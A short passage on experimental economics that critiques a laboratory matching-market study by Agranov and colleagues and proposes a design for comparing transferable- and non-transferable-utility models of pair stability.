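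These results do not show that payments make markets less stable, because Agranov and colleagues ran no markets without payments, and the other experiments used different payoffs and participants. Stability is also a stricter test with payments, because a pair has to agree on the right division as well as on each other. A direct comparison would use version 2 with full information and fix the division of each pair's surplus in half the sessions. If the TU and NTU models are both right, high types would pair with low types in the sessions with bargaining and with each other in the sessions with fixed divisions.

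Even that experiment would not show whether people outside the laboratory can transfer utility. The participants divided tokens worth ten cents each and earned about $25 from the experiment on top of a $10 fee, so income effects were negligible and everyone could afford the payments. The experimenters had designed it so that the answers to all four questions favoured TU, and they tested whether people can find a stable outcome when TU's assumptions hold.
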